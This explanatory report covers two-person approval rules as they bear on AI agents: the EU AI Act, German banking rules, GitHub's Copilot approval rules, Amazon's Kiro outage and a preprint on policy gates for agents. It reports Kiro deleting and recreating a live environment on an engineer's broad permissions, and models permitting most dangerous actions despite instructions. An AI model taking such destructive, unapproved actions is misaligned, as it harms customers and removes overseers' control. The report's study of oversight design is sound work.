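Two European rulebooks require a second person only for high-stakes decisions. The EU AI Act requires one for matches from face recognition and similar systems, and Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, requires one for loans that carry significant risk. The Act allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The German rules allow the department that proposes a loan to vote for it, but also require a vote from a separate department. Neither two-person rule mentions AI agents.

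### Two people for one face

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and access to essential services. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't set a minimum number of overseers.

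Paragraph 5 does set one for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count. A camera at a stadium entrance that checks each visitor against a blacklist does not count either because, according to the European Commission, the visitors actively step in front of it. A system that scans everyone walking through a shopping centre for banned shoplifters probably would count.

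If such a system matches a passer-by with someone on the banned list, the shopping centre may not act on the match or make any decision based on it until "at least two natural persons" have separately verified and confirmed it, under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. In law a natural person is a human being, so an AI agent can't be one of the two, even if it has its own account. NIST's control AC-5 is less restrictive on this point.

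According to the Act's preamble, the guard who ran the search may be one of the two people. *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from one or more organisations and to "include the person operating or using the system". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties of its own. This one is consistent with the article, which requires two people and doesn't exclude anyone.

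The guard still can't act alone, because at least one other person has to verify the match. Person separation has the same effect, but it treats the guard's own agreement as only a confirmation, while Article 14(5) counts it as one of the two required verifications. A rule that required two verifiers other than the operator would need three people.

Counting the guard as one of the two people makes more sense than counting the office manager for a payment. The office manager only confirms what he already intended, while the guard has to compare the faces, just as a colleague would. But a guard who has spent all week looking for one particular shoplifter may be too quick to think he has found him, which is a good reason to want the second person.

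How much the second person adds depends on whether the two check independently. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 false matches involve a lookalike who would fool anybody comparing the two pictures, and that a guard spots 80% of the others. One guard would pass the 20 lookalikes and 16 others, for a total of 36. Two guards working independently would pass about 23, because only about three of the others would get past both. If the second guard trusts the first, the number stays at 36.

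The article does not define "separately". A colleague who hears "it's him, can you confirm?" is making the same kind of primed check as most of the nurses in Sydney. Little proof is needed either, as the recital warns against unnecessary burdens and delays and suggests that automatic entries in the system's logs could be a sufficient record of the two verifications. Those entries can show that two accounts confirmed a match and when, but not whether the second guard looked at the pictures.

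Paragraph 5 also requires two people only for verifying the identification, not for deciding what to do about it. Once they have agreed on who the passer-by is, the guard could tell an agent to send him a letter banning him from the centre, and approve that letter alone, without breaching the paragraph.

### The exception and the new date

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies to them. The exemption can remove the second person in settings where a mistaken match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The recital justifies this only by referring to the "specificities" of those areas.

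Nobody has to comply with paragraph 5 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the group of uses that includes remote biometric identification. Legislators fast-tracked the package to beat the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

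If a system is already on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk rules will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A shopping centre that installs face recognition in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without a second verifier as long as the design stays much the same. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

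### Two votes for a loan

German banks already work under a two-person rule. BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), or "minimum requirements for risk management" (MaRisk), explains what the risk-management duties in the German Banking Act require of a bank. It is a supervisor's circular, not a statute. The current version is dated June 30, 2026 and took effect that day, but BaFin (2026) gave banks until January 1, 2027 to meet any additional requirements. MaRisk no longer covers the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly.

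MaRisk divides lending between two departments. The front office, *Markt*, initiates a loan and casts one vote, and the back office, *Marktfolge*, casts another. The two must have separate reporting lines up to and including the management board, so that no board member is in charge of both. The separation also applies when someone stands in for an absent colleague. A loan that carries significant risk needs approval from both departments, and if a committee takes the decision, its voting rules must prevent the other members from outvoting the back office.

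Suppose a loan officer in the front office proposes lending €2 million to a printing company. She can vote for her own proposal, but a second vote must come from someone who doesn't report to her or to her boss. This rule is stricter than Article 14(5), under which two guards on the same team could verify a match. A back-office employee whose pay and promotion don't depend on the front office should find it easier to refuse.

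If the two votes differ, the bank must either reject the loan or pass the decision to a higher level. Many of Schikora's officials gave in when they disagreed with a partner. MaRisk doesn't stop the two departments from talking, but it gives the reluctant one an alternative to giving in.

For the second vote, the back office must at least do a plausibility check, considering whether the front office's vote is sound and whether the amount and form of the loan are justifiable. The employee who votes must have access to all the essential loan documents, so they can look beyond the front office's summary, but the minimum doesn't require them to recalculate the printing company's ability to repay.

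MaRisk also comes close to binding an approval to the specific action approved. Increasing a loan, extending it, or changing a risk-relevant fact behind the original decision, such as the collateral or the purpose of the loan, counts as a new credit decision. Two votes for a €2 million loan to buy a printing press therefore don't cover a €3 million loan, or a €2 million loan to buy an office building. The bank may use a simpler procedure for extensions and for exceeding a limit if the risk allows it.

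Many loans need only one vote. Each bank decides which lending is too low in risk to need a second, and BaFin expects that standardised mass lending will usually qualify. A bank can also drop one of its own votes when an outsider initiated the loan, such as when a development bank receives a proposal from the customer's regular bank. If such a loan carries significant risk, the remaining vote should come from someone independent of sales.

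The rule is weaker for the management board. Each member may take credit decisions alone, up to a personal limit. The departments still vote where the risk requires it, but the board member can overrule them, and the bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report. Only a board member can exercise this power. It does not pass automatically to a deputy below board level, and on that wording an agent could not hold it either.

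### The relief for very small lenders

A very small institution may do without the two departmental votes. The circular defines "very small" as having a balance sheet of no more than €1 billion, averaged over four years. Size alone is not enough, because the institution also has to meet three conditions:

- its management takes a direct part in granting risk-relevant loans, and both processes those loans and decides on them itself;
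- this arrangement keeps the lending business orderly and appropriate to its risks;
- giving up the separation is proportionate, considering the volume and complexity of the lending.

The first condition is a compensating control that replaces a second department with senior people. It should prevent a junior loan officer from lending to a friend, since she no longer decides on such loans. It does much less to stop a manager from misjudging a borrower or lending to his own friend. MaRisk separately requires banks to keep conflicts of interest out of credit decisions, but at a very small lender, the person with the conflict may also be the one who has to notice it.

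The relief used to be narrower. In an article on the earlier rules, the consultancy PwC gave the limit as €100 million of lending, whereas the new limit is based on the size of the balance sheet. A bank with €600 million in loans and a balance sheet of €900 million would have been far above the old limit but is below the new one. It still has to show that going without separation is proportionate, which may be difficult at that size.

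An agent complicates the first condition. A two-director lender might want an agent to collect the borrower's accounts and draft the loan file, leaving the directors to read the draft and sign. The circular requires management to do the processing itself but does not specify how much of it software may do. The more the directors leave to the agent, the harder it is to argue that their involvement makes up for the missing department.

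### What a requester may approve

Neither rule bars people from approving an agent's action just because they requested it. Article 14(5) covers only one kind of AI output, and it lets the operator supply one of the two verifications. Under MaRisk, if the loan officer tells an agent to prepare the €2 million loan, she may approve the draft as the front office's vote but can't also cast the back office's vote. If she tells it to prepare a small standard loan that needs only one vote, MaRisk's voting rule lets her both request and approve it.

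When computers support the work, a bank must preserve the separation of functions through suitable procedures and safeguards. For larger loans, an agent that works for the loan officer should therefore not be able to enter the back office's vote. The rule's implications are less clear if both departments use the same agent. Two employees with separate bosses would cast the votes, which satisfies the organisational rule, but both might rely on the same misreading of the printing company's accounts. The plausibility check would catch this error only if the back-office employee opened the accounts.

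BaFin addresses AI more directly in the circular's rules on models, which expressly extend to AI. A bank must assess a model's suitability before using it, understand its limits, validate it regularly, and make sure it is sufficiently explainable, meaning that somebody can show how its inputs relate to its outputs. But the circular defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits an agent that scores borrowers better than one that fills in forms. The rules also concern whether the output is reliable, not who may approve an action based on it.

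The circular also requires a bank to specify in advance the products, customer segments and limits for which it permits automated credit decisions. The bank's rules on who may decide what must describe any use of automated models. This resembles the "flight plan" in NIST's blog post. A bank could use the same document to bar employees from approving loans that their own agents prepared, but that would be the bank's choice.

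MaRisk shows only what BaFin expects from the institutions it covers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, each apply their own rules. A firm supervised by one of them can't infer from MaRisk that its supervisor would accept a requester's approval of an agent's action.

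## GitHub's rule for code written by Copilot

GitHub, a website where software developers store code and work on it together, has an AI agent called Copilot that writes code on request. If a project requires approval for changes, the developer who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply that approval, so somebody else has to. A developer who works alone has nobody else to ask, so the rule's practical effect depends heavily on the project's other settings.

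### Pull requests and the author rule

A repository holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Developers usually edit a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which proposes adding their changes to the main version. Colleagues can read the changed lines, comment on them and approve them. Someone can then merge the pull request, which adds the changes to the main version.

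An administrator can use branch protection to require a minimum number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that authors cannot approve their own pull requests, so a minimum of one normally means that two people have agreed to every change. The administrator can also make GitHub cancel an approval when somebody adds code to the branch, which is a form of binding.

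Suppose Ruth and Owen run an online shop whose repository requires one approval. If Ruth corrects the sales-tax calculation by hand, she is the author and Owen has to approve the change. But she could instead ask Copilot cloud agent to make the correction. The agent writes the code and opens the pull request under its own account, so Copilot is the author. The rule that authors can't approve their own pull requests would then stop only Copilot from approving. Ruth would count as a second person, so she could approve the change and merge it without Owen ever seeing it.

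A check that only compares the approver's name with the author's would let someone approve code they had asked Copilot to write, so GitHub treats the requester like an author. GitHub says this "maintains the expected controls" in the required-approvals rule. The same applies to automations, in which the agent starts work on a schedule or after an event without anyone asking at the time. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, who cannot approve them.

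The agent can't approve or merge pull requests, including its own, or mark them as ready for review. It can add code to only one branch, and only people with write access to the repository can give it tasks.

To enforce its rule, GitHub has to know who asked Copilot for the code. It names Copilot as the author of the agent's changes and the requester as co-author, and links each change to a log of the agent's session. Since June 2026, a search for a person's pull requests also finds those that Copilot opened at their direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Automatically generated release notes used to credit such work to Copilot alone, but now credit both, as in "@monalisa with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). Stripe's instructions describe nothing similar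 for its agent keys.

The rule excludes some useful judgement. Ruth hasn't seen Copilot's code before, so she is about as likely as Owen to notice if the agent puts a decimal point in the wrong place. In that respect she resembles the guard checking a face match. But her approval, like the office manager's, offers little protection against a mistake or fraud in the request itself. GitHub still tells requesters to check Copilot's work thoroughly, but it treats their agreement as confirmation and doesn't count it as a required approval.

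### How the rule has changed

This restriction has existed for almost as long as the agent. In June 2025, GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* already told users they could not approve a Copilot pull request if they had assigned Copilot to the underlying issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). On July 23, 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* still said the requester could not approve the pull request, and added that someone else must.

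A week later, a partly Spanish version of the page from July 30, GitHub's *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, now allowed the requester to approve but did not count the approval towards the required number. Ruth could therefore record her approval, but she still needed Owen's. By May 2026 the wording covered anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, however they asked, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still had the same rule in September 2026.

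GitHub's pages are inconsistent. Its general page on approvals still had the 2025 wording in July 2026. Its page on the agent's risks and *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, both state that the requester can't approve. The difference affects which buttons Ruth can click, but her approval can't satisfy the requirement under either wording.

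GitHub has a separate control on running Copilot's code before anyone merges it. Many projects use GitHub Actions, an automation service, to run scripts called workflows that test or publish code, sometimes with access to passwords and other secrets. When Copilot changes a pull request, these workflows wait by default until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares this to the treatment of an outside contributor to an open-source project. In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators an option to skip this approval because waiting for it delays test results.

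Skipping the wait doesn't change who must approve the merge. But GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets, and Owen's later approval can't undo any harm the code did when it ran. Even with the wait in place, anyone with write access can click to let the workflows run, and everyone who can start the agent has that access. Ruth can therefore apparently approve workflow runs on code she requested, so the wait provides channel separation but not the person separation that the merge requires.

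### Copilot as an approver

GitHub also sells an AI reviewer, Copilot code review, which reads and comments on pull requests but for a long time could not approve them. In *Can copilot approve pull requests?*, a 2025 discussion on GitHub, a user asked for a way to let it give approvals. Someone replied that only real users could give formal approval and suggested that anyone who wanted automatic approvals set up a bot.

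In September 2026 GitHub began a public preview that allows Copilot to approve pull requests. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but by default that assessment is only advice. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. They can control this for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to certain files. Ruth and Owen might allow it for the shop's help pages but not for anything that handles payments. New code cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

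GitHub's documentation leaves unclear whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot wrote. GitHub describes the approval as meeting the requirement just as a teammate's does, and mentions no exception for Copilot's own code. Shortly before the preview, GitHub had also extended full reviews to pull requests opened by the cloud agent, so Copilot can review them. The page on the agent's risks suggests that the approval wouldn't count, since it requires a human to review and merge the agent's drafts. But the person who requested the change might satisfy that rule by reading the draft and merging it, while Copilot gives the required approval.

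The author rule may not prevent this. The cloud agent cannot approve pull requests, but the reviewer is a separate product with its own account name, which GitHub provides for other software to use. A check that compares account names could therefore treat the two as different parties. An administrator who wants a second person to review every Copilot change should leave the feature off until GitHub clarifies how the rule treats them.

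Copilot does not review files that list the outside software a project depends on, such as package.json. It also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so developers can test new instructions before merging them, but a pull request can also alter the instructions for its own review. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes can leave changes to dependency and instruction files to a person by keeping those files off the list that Copilot may approve. GitHub recommends adding a human review to Copilot's.

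### Four ways to set up the shop's repository

With two developers and one required approval, the rule works as intended. Ruth asks for the tax correction, Copilot writes it, and Owen reviews it. Ruth may have read it too, but her approval alone isn't enough to merge the pull request. Owen's review adds less if he starts from the agent's description of its changes, because that description influences what he looks for.

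The rule is less clear-cut if Owen also asks Copilot for a change. The July 30, 2025 page described an optional setting that requires approval of the latest addition to a pull request. Under that setting, the latest addition needed one more approval than usual. The person who had started the pull request could not give any of these approvals, but someone else who had asked Copilot for the latest change could. Ruth and Owen would have needed two approvals with only Owen eligible, and Owen could have approved code he had asked for himself, which Nash and Poland's rule would not have allowed. Later versions of the page omit this passage, and the current rule may differ.

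Suppose Owen leaves and Ruth keeps the approval requirement, with no exemption for herself. If Copilot writes the correction and Ruth reads and approves it, her approval doesn't count, so the change can't be merged until someone eligible approves it. The same would happen to code she wrote by hand, which is a point in favour of GitHub's rule. Without the rule, a lone developer could merge the agent's code more easily than her own.

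Ruth will probably exempt administrators instead. According to GitHub's general page on approvals, repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. Ruth then judges the change alone, if she reads it at all, and her merge serves as confirmation. The requirement is still worth keeping, because the cloud agent is subject to branch protection and cannot merge anything. It can propose a wrong tax rate but can't put it into the shop without her. This gives her channel separation, and the required number of approvals applies to everyone except her.

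Finally, Ruth could let Copilot approve the correction. If she wrote it by hand, Copilot code review's approval counts. The review usually takes under 30 seconds and costs an estimated $0.25 to $5 at the default level of effort, but it doesn't give her a second person's opinion. If Copilot wrote the correction, GitHub's documentation doesn't establish whether she could merge it on that approval. If she could, software would have both written and approved the change, and Ruth might have only asked for it and clicked the merge button. The approval might also add little, because by default the cloud agent already has Copilot code review check its code and tries to fix any problems before it finishes.

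Ruth would also be the administrator who switched the feature on, so the requirement would restrain her only as much as she chose. The same is true when she exempts herself, but then anyone who looks at the pull request later can see that it has no approval, whereas a Copilot approval makes the requirement look satisfied.

### An agent on the developer's own computer

GitHub's *Application card* distinguishes the cloud agent from Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal on the developer's computer and asks permission before it changes files or runs commands. The requester rule covers pull requests that the cloud agent creates. GitHub's description of the rule does not mention code that a local agent writes under the developer's account.

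The ordinary author rule should cover most of these cases. If Ruth's local agent corrects the tax calculation and she opens the pull request from her own account, GitHub treats her as the author and she can't approve it. Owen has to approve it, just as he would if the cloud agent had done the work. But the record may be worse, because Owen can't tell from the author's name that an agent wrote the code, whereas the cloud agent's changes carry Copilot's name and a link to the session log.

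A shared login creates another problem, because a local agent that could use Ruth's login might be able to approve Owen's pull requests in her name. GitHub would then record her approval even though she hadn't reviewed the code. The cloud agent has its own limited credentials and can't approve anything. Copilot CLI's permission prompts should give Ruth a chance to stop the local agent if she reads them.

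The gap could reappear if Ruth gave a local agent from another company its own GitHub account. That account would then be the pull request's author, and Ruth would be a different user. GitHub documents how it traces Copilot's work to the requester, but that description doesn't cover an ordinary account used by an agent. A team that uses such agents may need its own rule against people approving work they told an agent to do.

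### What small teams do about it

Small teams complained about the author rule well before Copilot could open pull requests. In *Allow code owners to review their own PRs*, a long GitHub discussion thread, one participant traced the request back to November 2017. A code owner is someone a project has made responsible for particular files, and the project can require a code owner's approval for any change to those files. A file's only code owner can approve everyone's changes to it except their own.

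The participants describe several ways of getting stuck. When two people own the same files and one goes on holiday, the other can't merge anything. A technical lead who fixes an urgent fault outside working hours has nobody to approve the repair. Another participant opens pull requests containing blank translations, which volunteers then fill in. He is the natural person to check their work, but GitHub doesn't let him approve it because he opened the pull request. In *Allow author to approve own PR if someone else has committed*, quilicicf describes a similar case in which a developer starts a change, falls ill, and can't approve it after a colleague finishes it.

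In the last two cases, the rule blocks a reviewer who could have offered a real second judgement, because it depends on who opened the pull request rather than who did the work. The bar on requesters has some of the same problem. Because Ruth wrote the one sentence asking for the code, she can't approve it, even though she has never seen any of its 500 lines.

Some of the workarounds meet the required number of approvals without adding an independent review. One team in the thread set up two bot accounts, because the bot that opened its automated pull requests could not also approve them. Others had considered giving people duplicate accounts, but one participant ruled this out because everyone in the organisation would need two. On Bitbucket, a competing service, a user in *Only default reviewer can't merge own PR when approval required* reported switching the check off, merging, and switching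 it back on. The same user sometimes asked a developer on the team to open the pull request instead, so that the developer was listed as the author and the user could approve it. GitHub's requester rule would also have trouble with this, because GitHub can record who instructed Copilot but not whose idea the change was.

Other teams loosen the rule openly. One participant recommended rulesets, a newer form of branch protection in which an administrator can list who may bypass the approval requirement. Code owners can then merge their own changes while everyone else still needs a review. Another team exempts its administrators because some files have only one owner. It wanted administrators to meet the other conditions, such as waiting for automated checks to finish, but the setting would also have required them to get approval. A third team let everybody merge and reported many disputes afterwards.

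Satisfied users rarely post in complaint threads, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that a small team should prefer openly bypassing the review rule to approving changes from a second account. Either way, only one person has judged the change, but a bypass doesn't record an approval from a reviewer who doesn't exist, and a colleague back from holiday can still find the changes that weren't reviewed.

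## Amazon's outage and the sign-off rule that followed

In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lost access to a tool called Cost Explorer in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption while using an engineer's permissions, without needing a second person's approval. Amazon blamed the permissions and introduced mandatory peer review. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies this.

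### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The Financial Times based its account of the interruption on four unnamed people familiar with it. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, which summarises that account, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that a service runs on. Replacing a faulty environment can be a sensible repair, but the service is unavailable until the new one is ready. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

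Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. A senior AWS employee said that engineers let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

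It is unclear why nobody else had to approve the change. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* suggests that the engineers could already act alone, so their agents could too. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* instead suggests that the agents' work did not get the approval that a person's work usually gets, which would mean that using an agent removed a check. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it.

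### Amazon's reply

Amazon responded in February 2026 that the cause was user error and "not AI as the story claims". It said the engineer's role, meaning the set of permissions used for the work, was misconfigured. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the event brief in comments to reporters, but its published statement gave no duration.

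The Financial Times had also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had not denied that the outage occurred.

Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. That is true of the permissions, because an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer may hold excessive permissions for years and never use them. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that people act with an understanding of what they should and should not do, whereas an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to". If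 he is right, a person's configuration mistake is more dangerous when an agent holds the role. Amazon says there is no evidence that errors are more common with AI tools, and one incident can't settle whether they are.

### How an agent can lose the second person

Suppose Lena, an engineer, always asks her colleague Marco before she changes a live system. Her team expects this, but her permissions would let her make the change alone. If Lena gives an agent her permissions, it can make the same changes, but it doesn't have her habit of asking. Unless someone tells the agent about the rule or the system enforces the rule, the second check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

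A rule that the system enforces is safer because it can hold a change by Lena or her agent until Marco approves it. But it can also fail if Lena's role is exempt, and an overly broad role may include that exemption. Amazon's explanation fits either failure, since the company didn't say in it whether the usual second approval was a team procedure or a technical barrier.

According to AWS, Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, and users configure which actions it can take. But the request goes to the engineer who is using Kiro, so this step doesn't require a second person's approval. GitHub, by contrast, doesn't count approval from the person who asked Copilot to write the code towards the required number of approvals.

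Asking the engineer to confirm the deletion could still have helped in December. An engineer who had asked for a small repair might well have stopped on seeing a request to delete the whole environment. One who expected the rebuild to be quick and harmless would have agreed, and in that case a colleague who knew the service better might have helped. Neither Amazon's statements nor the reports based on the newspaper's sources establish whether Kiro asked for authorisation. The engineer may have approved the deletion or set Kiro to proceed without asking.

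### Peer review for production access

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" after the incident. The one it described most specifically was mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Techzine reports that Amazon also introduced staff training.

The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counted as a peer or whether the review covered an agent's access. It also matters what the peer reviews. If Marco reviews each change before it reaches a live system, he can reject the deletion. If he only approves Lena's access for the afternoon, her agent could use it for something he never saw. His approval would then lack binding, because it would cover a period of access rather than one exact action.

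Reviewing access could still have prevented the December incident if the reviewer had noticed that the role was too broad. It would address the cause Amazon gave and take less time than checking every change, but it would not prevent harmful actions that fall within the permissions an engineer needs.

### The reported sign-off rule

The March report concerned Amazon's retail business, which had suffered four serious outages in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the underlying systems, used a regular weekly meeting on March 10 to discuss what had gone wrong. A document for the meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting,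 according to the Financial Times.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. The Decoder notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, but that an approval specifically for AI-assisted work was new.

In *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need this sign-off. In a second public statement, Amazon denied that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the newspaper may have misunderstood him. The published accounts don't resolve this, so it is safer to treat the sign-off as a reported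 rule than as established Amazon policy.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, also describes a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 retail systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers working on these systems had to document each change in an internal tool, pass automated checks and get two people to review their work. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". As described, the requirements applied whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon's denial was about requirements for engineers working with AI tools, so it does not clearly contradict this report.

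Both reported measures would have had to address quite different failures. Amazon said only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The March 5 outage, which led to 6.3 million lost orders according to internal documents cited by NDTV, followed a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process. An extra approver doesn't help if engineers can still release a change without approval.

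### A peer or a superior

Peer review only requires a second person, whereas the reported sign-off requires a more senior one. If Lena is a junior engineer and Marco a senior one, the sign-off gives her agent's work a more experienced reviewer. That could help catch a mistake like the one with the wiki. A colleague who had learned the system from the same page would probably have made the same error, but someone who had worked on the system for years might have known that the page was out of date.

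But as reported, the sign-off doesn't cover Marco's own agent. He can ask for a change, let the agent write it and approve the result without another senior engineer's agreement, unless Amazon's ordinary code review stops him. His experience may help him spot the agent's mistakes, but he is still reviewing a change he asked for. If senior engineers also have broader permissions, the rule leaves out the agents that could do the most damage. TechRadar's headline, *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*, suggests that the rule closes this gap, but the article describes senior engineers only as approvers.

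The sign-off rule also requires someone to decide which changes are "AI-assisted". Lena might ask a chatbot how a system works and then write the change herself, much as the engineer who relied on the wiki advice apparently did. A narrow definition would miss her change, but a broad one could cover most of the company's work, since Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The 90-day reset avoids this problem because it selects systems by how much harm a bad change could do. It also fits better with the guidance Terkowitz (2026) describes in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, which puts the outcome of an engineer's work above the choice of tools.

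The reported sign-off rule would probably not have applied to the December incident, because it came from the retail business and Cost Explorer belongs to AWS. Even if AWS had used the same rule, whether it applied would have depended on the engineer's seniority, which the published accounts don't give.

### Would a reviewer have stopped the change?

Nobody has published evidence that a second reviewer would have stopped Kiro. A plan that openly proposed deleting a live environment should have been easier to question than a wrong digit in a long form. A reviewer might have rejected it, or at least asked how long customers would be without the service. But if the agent had described the plan as a routine repair, a hurried reviewer might have passed it, as many nurses did when a colleague told them what to expect. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's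 top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions unreliable because people are "not terribly consistent".

AI-written changes can also look sound when they aren't. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Fortune (2026) that an assistant had written code based on false assumptions about his company's system. He thought the code could have passed a quick review, but it would have brought down the company's database. This is a single case from someone with a commercial interest in the subject, but it shows why a reviewer needs to know the system as well as read the code.

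Amazon has not published how long its reviews take. Suppose Marco is responsible for six junior and mid-level engineers, each of whom submits three AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, he would spend four and a half hours a day on sign-offs. Five minutes per review would cut that to an hour and a half, but would leave him little time to look beyond the agent's explanation.

In the opinion piece *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, objects that peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Even if Amazon is right, fewer staff would leave less time for reviews, while AI tools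 let the remaining engineers produce more code to review.

The value of those reviews depends on the system being changed. Amazon received no customer enquiries about the 13-hour Cost Explorer outage, whereas the March 5 outage reportedly lost the company millions of orders in about six hours. A change to the checkout page could easily justify two careful reviewers, but a change to a spending report might need only one, or a limit on what the agent can delete.

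## An experiment that moves approval outside the model

A limit on what an agent can delete is only useful if the agent can't remove it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system in which separate software, not the language model, decides whether each of an agent's actions may run. The share of disguised attacks that got through fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. Jing also told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions, although that figure includes cases where the model did ask for approval. Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the system and the tests, and the paper is a preprint submitted to the IEEE, an engineering society.

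### One deletion, four roles

Suppose the office manager tells an agent to delete an old draft of the brochure. In a simple setup, the agent writes a command and the computer runs it. Jing puts four roles in between: a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor.

The planner drafts the action as either an ordinary command or a structured record that gives the operation, the file's full path and any other details. The record is easier to check because the policy gate doesn't have to work out what a line of code would do.

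The policy gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the deletion go ahead automatically, "deny" blocks it unless somebody explicitly overrides the verdict, and "ask" holds it until a person approves it. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the system rejects the deletion and attributes the decision to no one. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so its verdict on a given deletion doesn't depend on which language model proposed it.

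If the rules call for "ask" and the office manager approves, the executor checks the approval again and deletes the file. The system records each stage in a ledger, from the gate's verdict to a closing entry. The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, such as a deletion with no closing entry. The auditor runs after the event, so it can't stop an action.

The agent can propose anything but can't change the gate, the rules or the ledger. Clark and Wilson likewise wanted to separate running a program from controlling the list of who may run it. Jing compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, which drafted, reviewed and carried out orders.

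"Ask" requires a human, but Jing doesn't require anyone other than the requester. An office manager who approves a deletion he asked for is only confirming his own request. The design therefore provides channel separation, and a firm that wanted person separation would have to add its own rule about who may answer.

### An approval for one exact action

Each approval covers only the exact file of instructions that the executor will run. When the gate gives its verdict, it calculates a digest, a short code that depends on every byte of that file. The gate and the executor both recalculate the digest before anything runs, and if the digest has changed, the approval is void. The RGL250 device that Nash and Poland described gave payment instructions the same kind of protection.

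An approval also works only once. If the office manager approves a deletion on Monday, the agent can't reuse that approval on Tuesday, when a file with the same name might contain the final brochure. The executor itself records each approval it uses, so a fault elsewhere in the system can't make a used approval valid again.

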